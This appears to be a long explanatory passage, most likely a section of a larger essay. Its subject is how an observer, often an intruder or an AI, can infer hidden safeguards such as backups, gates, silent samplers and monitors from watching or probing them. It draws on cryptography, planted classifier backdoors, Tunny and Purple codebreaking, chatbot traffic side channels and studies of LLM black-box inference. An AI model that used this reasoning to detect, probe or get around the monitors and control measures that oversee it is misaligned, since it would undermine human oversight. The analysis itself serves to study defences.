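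This changes if one success would bring repeated gains. If a successful attempt showed that the intruder could safely get past the gate ten times in all, success would be worth 50, and trying would be worthwhile at any probability of a backup below five sixths. Fudenberg and Levine showed that players who are patient and expect to play for long enough will experiment enough to bring play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which such mistaken beliefs no longer affect what anyone does. Their result is less relevant to an intruder that could not try again after one failure.

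Even the operators may not know whether a backup that has never been triggered works until they run a drill or have an accident. Anyone watching a drill can learn the same thing without intervening, because the drill exercises the part of the system that ordinary traffic never reaches.

### When the prior favours an unseen safeguard

An observer shouldn't assume that a safeguard doesn't exist just because they haven't seen it act. Suppose they start out 90% sure that there is a backup, then watch 300 requests without seeing it react. If the backup would have reacted visibly to 1% of such requests, the probability that it exists falls to 31%. If it would have reacted to only 0.01%, the probability barely changes. If it reacts only when the gate fails, and the gate never failed, the observer should still be 90% sure.

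An observer could have good reasons for such a high prior. Regulations may require backups, engineers may install them by habit, and accident reports from similar systems may describe them in action. A well-read AI would know much of this, and a backup it had only inferred could deter it. But by the same reasoning, operators could deter an AI with a backup that doesn't exist, as long as their claims are plausible and the AI doesn't test them.

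Getting past a safeguard usually takes more than knowing that it exists. A burglar who knows about vaults in general will expect a lock, but could still need up to $10^{10}$ attempts to guess a randomly chosen combination. Knowing how owners tend to behave can be much more useful. If half of them never change the factory combination, and the burglar knows it, the first attempt has an even chance of working.

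## When the answer is in the data but too costly to compute

An observer who has recorded a cipher's output can test guesses at the key on their own computer, where the system can't slow the guesses down or detect them. Only the number of guesses needed protects the key, and only until somebody finds a better method than guessing. Some secrets don't need this protection because the recording contains no information about them.

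### A one-time pad on two bits

Suppose the sampler's operators write a note of which requests they copied, with 1 for copied and 0 for not copied, and send it to a reviewer. Both sides hold the same list of random bits, called a *one-time pad*. Where the pad has a 1, the operators flip the corresponding bit of the note, and the reviewer later flips it back. An observer who knows that the sampler copies one request in fifty at random intercepts the encrypted note for two requests, which is 10:

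| Original note | Probability before | Pad that would turn it into 10 | Chance of that pad | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 96.04% | 10 | 25% | 96.04% |
| 01 | 1.96% | 11 | 25% | 1.96% |
| 10 | 1.96% | 00 | 25% | 1.96% |
| 11 | 0.04% | 01 | 25% | 0.04% |

The four pads are equally likely, so the observer was equally likely to intercept 10 whatever the note was. The middle fraction in Bayes' rule is therefore one, so the probabilities don't change. Trying every pad doesn't help, because it produces every possible note. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this *perfect secrecy* and proved in a 1949 paper that it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

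It also requires a new pad each time. Suppose the operators use the same two bits the next day and send 11. The two encrypted notes differ only in the second bit, so the original notes do too. The observer now knows that the sampler copied the second request on exactly one of the two days, an outcome that had a probability of about 4% beforehand. A pad also doesn't hide the fact that someone sent a note. If the operators sent notes only on days when the sampler had copied something, the observer could tell which days those were without reading the notes.

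### Stretching a short key

Sharing a random bit for every bit of traffic is inconvenient, so most real systems stretch a short key instead. Suppose the operators repeat two key bits to cover four requests, and the observer intercepts 0110. Only four of the sixteen possible notes could have produced it: 0110, 0011, 1100 and 1001. The observer has ruled out 0000, which had been by far the likeliest, and knows the sampler copied exactly two requests.

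A good cipher also leaves information about the key in the record, but makes it very hard to extract. In the earlier example of a gate that uses a secret 128-bit key to reject a tenth of harmless requests, a wrong key has about one chance in $2^{141}$ of matching a log of 300 decisions with 30 rejections. There are $2^{128}$ keys, so the chance that at least one wrong key fits is about 1 in 6,600. But a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

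With *public-key* encryption, the observer doesn't need a log. Anyone can look up the public key, which encrypts messages, and that key determines the private key that decrypts them. The private key stays secret only because calculating it from the public key takes too much computation.

Cryptographers define this kind of secrecy by comparing the cipher with pure chance. A key $k$ selects a function $F_k$, and $R$ is a function that gives an independent random answer to every new input. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, who introduced the idea in the 1980s, called $F$ a *pseudorandom function* if, for every efficient test $A$, the difference

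$$\left|\Pr[A^{F_k} = 1] - \Pr[A^{R} = 1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length as keys get longer. The superscript means that the test can submit inputs of its choice and see the answers. So an intruder who experiments on such a gate is hardly better off than one who only watches. That was not true of the queue or the alarm, where one well-chosen intervention could settle what years of watching could not.

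Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Theorists have derived the existence of one-way functions from several other unproved assumptions, but not from P ≠ NP alone.

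If AI proved that P ≠ NP, no encryption would be broken. Even a proof that P = NP might give only a method too slow to use, and one-time pads would be safe in either case. These points qualify the warning by Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets" would be at risk if AI solved P versus NP.

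### When learning a rule would break a cipher

The hardness results for finite-state machines in the previous section apply only to learners that have to produce a small machine, but an intruder could use any program that predicts what the system will do. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning to predict can be infeasible too. If an efficient learner could predict every finite-state machine from random examples, even slightly better than by guessing, someone could use it to break RSA, a widely used public-key scheme. The same is true of Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no inputs with "and", "or" and "not".

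The argument shows how a successful learner could be used to break public-key encryption. An attacker can encrypt their own messages with the public key to produce any number of examples that pair an encrypted message with the last bit of the original. Someone with the private key could compute that bit with a fairly small formula, as long as each example also includes some intermediate results that anyone can work out, so the learner should be able to learn this rule. It could then predict the last bit of other people's messages, and earlier work had shown that even slightly reliable predictions of that bit are enough to recover the whole message.

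For finite-state machines, this barrier applies only to passive learners. Angluin's L\* algorithm avoids it by testing whether the machine accepts inputs the learner chooses (membership queries) and by checking its guesses on random inputs. For Boolean formulas, Angluin and Kharitonov later proved, under similar assumptions, that choosing the inputs doesn't help.

These theorems show only that some rules in each class are hard to learn. An ordinary spam filter doesn't contain RSA, and a defender can't assume the filter is hard to predict just because someone could write a formula that is hard to predict. Defenders who want this protection have to build it into the system.

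### Planted behaviour that no efficient tester can find

Someone could also build a hidden behaviour into an AI model. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a client who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. The company trains it so that anyone with a secret key can change its answer by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the client may be unable to detect the hidden behaviour.

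One of their proofs covers clients who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It works for any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions exist. Without the key, no efficient tester can find any input on which the altered classifier and the unaltered one disagree. Another proof covers clients who can also inspect the training data and every number inside the model. It applies only to certain simple training methods, and it assumes the hardness of some problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

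Both proofs rule out only efficient detection. The answer is in the model, and a client with unlimited computing power could find it. The proofs also assume that someone planted the behaviour deliberately and with skill, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything similar. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that, for some kinds of model, a defender can remove planted behaviour without detecting it.

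### What AI found in 2026

The main evidence for all these assumptions is that experts have tried to refute them and failed. AI models can now try as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard that would resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

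The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break because the work grows exponentially with key size. Designers can compensate for this kind of attack by doubling the key size, though that would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Designers had no such remedy for SIKE, an earlier candidate for a post-quantum standard, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop.

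The model also improved the best attacks on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds and the attack works on only seven, so the full cipher is safe from it. Even against seven rounds, an attacker would need the encrypted versions of about $2^{105}$ inputs of their choice. At first, the model stopped searching and reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, so an AI's failure to break a system may be weak evidence that the system is secure. Finding the attack took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

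Two results from the autumn matter in theory but don't break any system in use. In October an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The hypothesis was, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a standard logic problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed it. But according to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The result also leaves open whether one-way functions exist.

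In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems about *structured* lattices, whose regularities make encryption more efficient. Some post-quantum standards rely on such lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly than for earlier attacks as one part of the scheme gets larger. But the standards keep that part at a fixed size, and at that size the attack needs far more computation than existing ones. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

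Anthropic found no better attack on *unstructured* lattices, and CIRG considers other findings in the same release meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. The 2022 proof about clients who can inspect the whole model relies on unstructured lattices, so this year's work somewhat strengthens the case that people can hide behaviour in a model even when every number in the model is public.

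In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the US post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether longer keys would be enough, as with HAWK, or whether the affected schemes are beyond repair, like SIKE. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

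They have not named the affected schemes either. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. If he is right about RSA, Kearns and Valiant's argument can no longer rely on one of its assumptions. Others have since proved similar results by assuming that lattice problems are hard.

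Goldwasser's essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) appeared the day before the joint statement. She denies that the mathematical foundations of digital security are crumbling. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, partly because nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She thinks confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but other cryptographers make similar arguments. Willison (2026) quotes one who thinks this is an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is replacing its public-key systems anyway.

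AI can help designers too. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes two teams that posted proofs of the same result about three hours apart in July. Both teams credited the same AI model with the central idea.

HAWK shows that surviving human scrutiny is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. CIRG asks the companies to publish what their models tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Without such reports, outsiders hear about the successes and can't tell whether the other systems resisted or were never tested.

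### Secrets that no algorithm can recover

Suppose the operators review one request in fifty, and an observer can see which ones afterwards because reviewers contact the users. If a cipher with a secret key makes the choices, a long enough list of them determines the key, and therefore every future choice. If the operators instead use fresh physical randomness, such as electronic noise, for each request, even an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from past choices only that the next request has a one in fifty chance of review. Ordinary random number generators are a poor substitute for either method, because an observer can predict some common ones exactly after seeing a few hundred outputs.

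| Secret | What the observer's record contains | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Which request physical noise will select next | Only the rate of selection | Seeing the selection itself |
| A note encrypted with a one-time pad | The note's length | The pad, or another note encrypted with it |
| A random combination that nobody has entered in view | Nothing | Trying combinations on the lock |
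| Which request a keyed cipher will select next | Enough past selections to determine the key | A much better algorithm |
| A private key | The public key, which determines it | A much better algorithm |

No advance in mathematics could expose the first three secrets, but a careless implementation could leak them through a side channel. For example, the channel could reveal which requests the system selected, even if the choice was completely random.

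The last two could fail without any change to the system. Anthropic and OpenAI note that the weaknesses they found have always existed, so anyone who recorded the affected traffic years ago may already have all they need to read it. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned in the advisory Tsai quotes that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. Changing the key doesn't protect a message that someone has already recorded. It does help with the sampler, where an old key predicts only past selections, so operators who change the key every day lose little if someone works out an old one.

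## How much watching alone has revealed

Ciphers also provide the best evidence that watching can work. During the Second World War, codebreakers in Britain and the United States worked out the designs of two cipher machines they had never seen. They couldn't feed the machines their own inputs, so they relied on intercepted radio traffic, some documents, and what they already knew about ciphers.

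### The Lorenz machine

In the summer of 1941, British listening posts picked up encrypted German teleprinter messages between Vienna and Athens. A machine made by the Lorenz company had encrypted them, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park came to call it Tunny. A teleprinter represents each letter by five symbols, each a dot or a cross. Tunny encrypted a message by adding a stream of other letters, the *key*, to it symbol by symbol. Two equal symbols add up to a dot and two different ones to a cross, so adding the same key again restores the message.

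In *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, Tiltman recalls that his team had no outside information about the system and no experience with ciphers of this type. But he knew of the Vernam system, an earlier design that adds a key to teleprinter text, and according to Codes and Ciphers' *The Lorenz Cipher*, he soon recognised that the new messages were enciphered in a similar way.

Each message began with twelve letters in clear, which the codebreakers took to be the starting positions of twelve wheels. Two messages with the same twelve letters should then have the same key, and adding them together should remove it:

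$$Z_1 + Z_2 = (C_1 + K) + (C_2 + K) = C_1 + C_2$$

Here $C$ is a message, $K$ is the key and $Z$ is what the Germans transmitted. According to the codebreakers' own report on Tunny, reproduced on the website Codes and Ciphers, some of these sums began with the same five or six letters. Stock opening phrases would have that effect, so the guess about the cipher was probably right.

To separate such a sum into two messages, a codebreaker tries a likely word in one and checks whether this produces German at the same point in the other. The first attempts produced only fragments. On 30 August 1941, the Germans sent two very long transmissions with the same twelve letters. An operator had typed the same message twice by hand, with different spacing, misspellings and corrections. By the 3,976th letter, where the shorter version ended, the two were more than 100 letters out of step. Tiltman could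 therefore use what he had read in one version to predict what came next in the other. If the operator had repeated the message exactly, the sum would have been only dots.

Tiltman took about ten days to read both versions. Subtracting the text left him with 3,976 letters of pure key, but his colleagues made no progress with it for about four months. The report on Codes and Ciphers attributes the delay to the wrong hypothesis that each of the key's five streams of dots and crosses was a sum of short repeating patterns.

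The mathematician Bill Tutte had a small clue. The last of the twelve opening letters took only 23 values, while the others took 25. Tutte says in *FISH and I* that he wrote out the first stream in rows of 575 symbols, which is 23 times 25, mostly because he "thought it best to seem busy". He noticed repeated patterns running diagonally down the page, which meant they recurred every 574 symbols. He then tried rows of 41, which divides 574, and found even more repeats.

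The first stream turned out to be the sum of two others. One came from a wheel with 41 positions that moved at every letter, and the other from a wheel with 43 positions that sometimes paused. Bletchley called these the chi and psi wheels. The rest of the research section then helped find a similar pair in each of the other four streams. All five psi wheels moved or paused together, under the control of two further wheels. The twelve wheels had about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of starting positions, but the codebreakers didn't have to search them because they could study the wheels a few at a time.

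### Why the pattern showed through

Adding each symbol $k_t$ of a stream to the next one shows where the chi wheel changes:

$$k_t + k_{t+1} = (\chi_t + \chi_{t+1}) + (\psi_t + \psi_{t+1})$$

The last bracket is a cross only if the psi wheel moved and its new symbol differed from the old one. In 1941 the psi wheels moved at about 70% of letters, and fewer than half of the neighbouring symbols on them differed, so this happened less than 35.2% of the time. The rest of the time, the left side correctly showed whether the chi wheel's symbol had changed. Each position on the 41-position wheel came round about 97 times in the recovered key. If each pass gave the right answer 65% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote would be right about 99.9% of the time.

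By March 1942 the Germans had rearranged the psi wheels so that about 70% of neighbouring symbols differed. The last bracket was then a cross about half the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.5$), so each pass was no better than chance and more passes didn't help. The report on Codes and Ciphers concludes that Bletchley would probably never have broken the machine if the Germans had always set the wheels this way. Tutte thinks neither the poor patterns nor the long repeated message would have been enough on its own for Bletchley to break it.

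The correction came too late, because the codebreakers already knew that the psi wheels paused together. Each psi wheel's symbol now changed half the time, but any two symbols both changed or both stayed the same about 70% of the time. In German text, the corresponding figure was about 60%. Tutte calculated that if he compared the first two streams of a message with the known patterns of the first two chi wheels, the right starting positions would give a match about 54% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. In a message of 4,000 letters, that is 2,160 matches instead of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. The right pair of positions would stand out among the 1,271 possible pairs. Engineers built Colossus, an early electronic computer, to count the matches.

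Once the codebreakers knew the design, they no longer needed an operator to make a mistake. Tutte later recovered unknown wheel patterns from a single message of 15,000 letters.

Bletchley's codebreakers had worked out how the German cipher machine behaved. Reversing every symbol on the chi and psi wheels leaves the key unchanged, so they couldn't tell from any message which version the Germans used, but they could read the traffic without knowing. Their working copy, described on Codes and Ciphers, used switches instead of wheels. A real machine arrived from a field marshal's communications train after the German surrender.

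Knowing how a cipher machine works is sometimes not enough to read its messages. When the Germans stopped sending the twelve letters in late 1942, Bletchley could for a time read only messages that shared a key, according to the report on Codes and Ciphers. Tutte writes that his colleagues figured out how another German machine, Sturgeon, worked but never found a way to use that knowledge to read messages. They never broke a third machine, Thrasher. In *Colossus*, Copeland thinks it was probably a one-time-tape machine, which would have given it perfect secrecy if nobody reused a tape.

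### Purple

The American team had less help from operators. In February 1939 the Japanese foreign ministry began to replace an older cipher machine, whose messages the Americans could already read, with one they later called Purple. The Americans learned the starting date from a message in the older system. *Preliminary Historical Report on the Solution of the "B" Machine* (Friedman, 1940) describes the 18 months of work that followed.

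Six letters were unusually common in the new messages, as they had been in the old ones. The team guessed that the new machine also treated six letters separately from the other twenty, and by April they had worked out how it encrypted those six. They could then read fragments of each message. In one of Friedman's examples, they could guess "The Japanese government requests that" from "-HE -A-A-E-E ---ER--E-- REQ-E--- -HA-". Some messages also quoted documents that the army's intelligence staff found. Using these guesses and documents, the team recovered long stretches of about 15 messages.

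This gave Friedman's team both the input and the output of the machine, but the team still saw no pattern in the other twenty letters. The encrypted text contained fewer repetitions than random letters would have. The designers had suppressed repetition so thoroughly that the lack of it was a regularity, and the team suspected that this regularity would eventually reveal how the machine worked.

They also needed more messages encrypted from the same starting point. Each message used one of 120 settings, and the wiring changed daily, so even messages with the same setting looked unrelated. The team found a way to cancel out the wiring changes for six messages that shared a setting. On 20 September 1940 they saw repeated sequences in the result, and a week later they had two complete translations. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1940* (2024), Genevieve Grotjan found the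 decisive patterns and Leo Rosen realised that telephone switches could reproduce them.

The solution also raised doubts about the Americans' copy of the older machine. The copy was built around a rotating contact device, but Friedman now suspected that the original used telephone switches, like the newer machine. The copy had been decrypting messages well enough even though its parts may have differed from the original's.

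Both teams had a large supply of messages and could guess parts of the text. Both also started from a small family of plausible designs, since Tunny resembled the Vernam system and Purple kept a feature of its predecessor. The German operator's mistake helped a great deal, but the Americans succeeded with documents they had located and a year and a half of patient work.

### What encrypted chatbot traffic gives away

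The codebreakers studied the text of encrypted messages, but a side channel, such as the length or timing of messages, can reveal something even when the encryption is sound. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as they write them, often one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Standard web encryption hides the text but adds only a constant amount to its length, so anyone on the same network can see how long each piece is and when it was sent.

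In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the sizes and timings of a conversation's encrypted pieces reveal about its subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to a chatbot 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that the service couldn't reuse a stored answer. Then they trained classifiers on the sizes and timings and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

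They repeated this with 28 models. For 17 of them, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure where 100% means ranking every money-laundering conversation above all the others and chance is roughly 50%. Sizes alone were usually enough, while timings alone gave much weaker results. Conversations with two older Google models, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, were harder to classify, but the scores were still 82% and 84%.

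In their most alarming result, McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper who watches 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's summary of the work, cautions that these are projections from limited data. For several models, the published share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would produce exactly that drop, which suggests how limited the data are. By the rule of three, seeing no false alarms in a test of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, or about 13 false alarms for each target conversation. The experiment is strong evidence that the topic leaks, but much weaker evidence that an eavesdropper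 could pick out one conversation in 10,000.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece, in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral does something similar. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice. Sending tokens in groups of five, or mixing in fake pieces, lowered the score by about as much on a similar model. The fake pieces typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

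*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that such leaks are by-products of efficient transmission, not faults in the encryption. Sending data in equal-sized pieces at a constant rate would hide far more, but it would also waste bandwidth and make users wait.

More recently, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten small open models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026). A classifier used the sizes, directions and timings of the traffic to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. It was right 76.7% of the time about which of six kinds of request the user had made. This suggests that someone who can see the traffic to a defended system's hidden monitor might learn which model does the monitoring. However, the classifier chose from a known list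 and had labelled examples of every item on it.

An eavesdropper on a chatbot listens passively, but first needs those labelled examples, which means putting many questions to the same service to learn what each topic looks like. Suppose the sampler delays each copied request by a millisecond. If response times otherwise vary by only a tenth of a millisecond, the copied requests stand out. If they vary by 20 milliseconds, the observer can only look for a shift in the average response time, which is 0.02 milliseconds when the sampler copies one request in fifty. Detecting that shift takes about four million requests. The observer also needs to know the average without sampling, which they might learn if the sampler broke down for a while.

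### Experiments that other people ran

Such a breakdown would be a natural experiment, and an observer's records can contain many of them. The repeated Tunny message was one. The German operator kept the key fixed and changed the text, which is what a codebreaker with access to the machine would have chosen to do. Other pairs of messages had opening letters that differed only in the first position. The codebreakers read 20 or 30 letters of one such pair by assuming that the keys differed only in the first stream. They concluded that the first letter set a wheel that affected only that stream. An experimenter would also have changed one setting at a time, to isolate its effect.

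An observer can also learn from other people's probing. If a gate's threshold is known to lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and a user sends a request that scores 0.7, everyone who sees the result can halve that range. Someone who watches hundreds of other users get blocked can learn from their mistakes without losing an account.

An outage of the gate can reveal the backup, but outages rarely happen at random. Suppose a filter stops half of all harmful requests and tends to crash during surges in which the share of harmful requests doubles from 1% to 2%. The observer sees 0.5% of requests do harm when the filter is on and 2% when it is off, and might conclude that the filter stops three quarters of harmful requests.

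A published incident report can reveal even more, because its writers have looked inside the system. A report that mentions how reviewers discovered an incident might reveal the silent sampler, which would not show up in any log of requests. But incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so they are a poor guide to how often a safeguard works. They can also be out of date by the time they appear, since operators usually fix whatever went wrong.

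### What a model brings from its training

Language models learn from text that includes many reports of other people's experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence to someone who only reads it. Their experiments were an early demonstration that a system trained only on recorded data can learn how to experiment.

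In the simplest case, an AI agent learned to imitate an expert. The expert set each of five variables in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The network of causes changed every time, but in the training examples variable D never influenced variable E. The researchers then tested the agent on networks where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the influence and used it almost as well as possible. In another test with ten variables, it correctly limited its experiments to the five marked as relevant, even in combinations it had never seen.

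The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, by altering objects and observing the results. The prompt contained four worked examples, whose answers covered only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could still find the answer when it was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

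These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The training data contained an expert's interventions, and the agent had to intervene in each new network to learn how it worked. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that merely observing the network was not enough. The agent had passively learned a method for investigating small networks without feedback. A model that has read many accounts of security testing may likewise know how to investigate a safeguard, but it would still have to run the tests or find records of someone else running them.

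General knowledge of how people build safeguards changes a model's prior without adding anything to the log of the particular system. A model that knows from public text that most companies use one of a few designs can start with a much shorter list of possibilities. This can save an enormous amount of work when the log supports only one design on the list. Tutte could recover the wheel patterns from a message of 15,000 letters because he already knew what kind of machine had produced it.

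An observer's list of possible designs can be wrong. Bletchley's codebreakers lost months because they assumed that every part of the key repeated at short intervals. The psi wheels sometimes paused, which broke the repetition. The codebreakers could tell that the assumption was failing because no such pattern fitted the key. An observer gets no such warning if the wrong design fits the log as well as the right one.

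### When watching is enough

A cipher machine is an unusually good subject for an observer, because most of its parts are always at work. During the 3,976 letters of the recovered key, each of Tunny's wheels went round dozens of times. In a defended system, the gate handles every request but the backup may never act. An observer therefore needs a workload varied enough to exercise the part they care about (for a linear system, the precise condition is called persistent excitation). A service with millions of users is more likely to provide one than a service with a few.

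The part's activity must also affect something the observer records. Tunny's chi wheels affected every letter, but the silent sampler has no effect that a user can see. With plenty of data, a weak effect may be enough, as Tutte's 54% match rate was. If the effect disappears, as the trace of a single chi wheel did when the Germans corrected the psi patterns, the observer has to look for another signal.

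The observer also needs a list of possible designs that includes the right one. If several designs on the list fit the record, they must agree about whatever the observer wants to know. The reversed wheel patterns were harmless because both versions gave the same key. But an intruder who plans to disable the gate would need to tell apart two designs that behave alike until it is disabled. Even with the right list, the observer has to be able to do the computation, which a sound cipher prevents.

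Finally, the mechanism has to stay the same long enough for the observer to learn it. An observer who sees 1,000 ordinary requests a day can locate the gate's threshold to within about 0.002 by evening, but has to start again if the operators choose a new threshold at random overnight. But changing the settings protects less than changing the design. According to Copeland, the Germans changed the chi patterns monthly until the summer of 1944 and daily after that. They also made the movement of the psi wheels more complicated, but Bletchley went on reading Tunny messages until the end of the war in Europe.

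## What language models infer from observation and from experiment

These conditions make it possible to work out a mechanism, but someone still has to do it. Bletchley had a long stretch of Tunny's key for about four months before Tutte saw the pattern in it. To test how well language models do this, researchers give them systems whose rules only the researchers know.

### Random examples and chosen questions

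Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three kinds of black box. The first was a short program that turns a list of whole numbers into one number, for instance by picking out the third. The second produced strings of letters by a rule, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third was a formula from economics for the value of a basket of goods:

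$$U = \Big(\sum_i a_i\, x_i^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

Here $x_i$ is the quantity of good $i$. The model learned only which of two baskets was worth more, and had to estimate the weights $a_i$ and the exponent $r$.

GPT-4o saw between 2 and 100 random examples and then stated the rule. Another version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of the programs and languages, and the researchers measured the numerical error on the formula. For comparison, they ran Bayesian learning algorithms from earlier work on each kind of problem.

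With only a few examples, GPT-4o beat the Bayesian learners on the programs and languages, possibly because of what it knew from training. But it stopped improving at about ten examples, while the Bayesian learners kept improving. An identifiability limit would have stopped them too, so the extra examples contained information that GPT-4o didn't use.

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because earlier researchers had designed the Bayesian learners for these particular kinds of rule. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the plateau at ten examples is weak evidence about current models.

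The formula's examples can reveal only the ratios of its weights, because doubling every weight changes no comparison between baskets. Similarly, a log of blocked requests can't reveal the scale of a gate's scores. The strings raise Gold's problem, since the random examples include only strings that the rule allows. A Bayesian learner can partly get around this if it knows that the strings are a random sample, because strings with unequal numbers of As and Bs would probably have turned up if the rule allowed them.

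In a second set of tests, GPT-4o started with ten random examples and then chose up to 50 inputs of its own. Its scores rose on all three kinds of black box and kept rising with more queries. In one case, the rule was some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o had inferred the order of the letters but not the counts. It tried ABCCCC, which the black box rejected, and later ABCC, which it accepted. Random examples would never have included a rejection. On the other two kinds of black box, chosen inputs returned the same kind of answer as random ones, but GPT-4o still did better when it chose the inputs.

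To find out why, Geng and colleagues used a *yoked* design, which psychologists had developed to study human learners. They showed GPT-4o the results of its own earlier queries as if they were ordinary observations, without the reasoning that had led to them. GPT-4o did worse than when it had made the queries itself. Llama-3.3-70B did about as well with GPT-4o's results as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than with its own queries. The Bayesian learners didn't consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either.

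GPT-4o's queries were therefore useful mainly because they tested its hypotheses at the time. An ideal reasoner would draw the same conclusion from the same results, whoever had made the queries. A model with GPT-4o's weakness will learn less than an ideal reasoner from watching other users probe a gate.

People who inspected GPT-4o's worst answers found that 17 of 20 on the programs were needlessly complicated and 16 of 20 on the formula overlooked some of the data. Neither fault comes from missing data, so better models or methods could correct both. When GPT-4o could analyse the evidence in writing between queries, its average score rose from 43.4 to 50.8 on the programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on the languages.

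### Right predictions from an incomplete mechanism

Newer language models can predict a system very well and still report little of its mechanism. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts models in an imaginary laboratory of crystals. Each crystal has a resonance frequency and other properties, such as temperature and conductivity. A hidden structural causal model, drawn at random for each trial, determines how the properties affect each other and the frequency. The language model gets some earlier measurements and can adjust one property at a time on a test crystal. It then has to predict a second crystal's frequency from its other properties and report which variables affect which.

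The researchers scored the stated causal graph as well as the prediction. *Precision* is the share of the stated arrows that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true arrows that the model stated. The *F1 score* combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is low if either is low. On graphs with six variables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored as follows:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
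|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 measurements | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 measurements | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 measurements, 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

When GPT-5.2 could only observe, almost all the causal arrows it stated were correct, but it left out two thirds of the true ones. It identified the direct causes of the frequency and their weights nearly perfectly. The arrows it missed were between the other properties.

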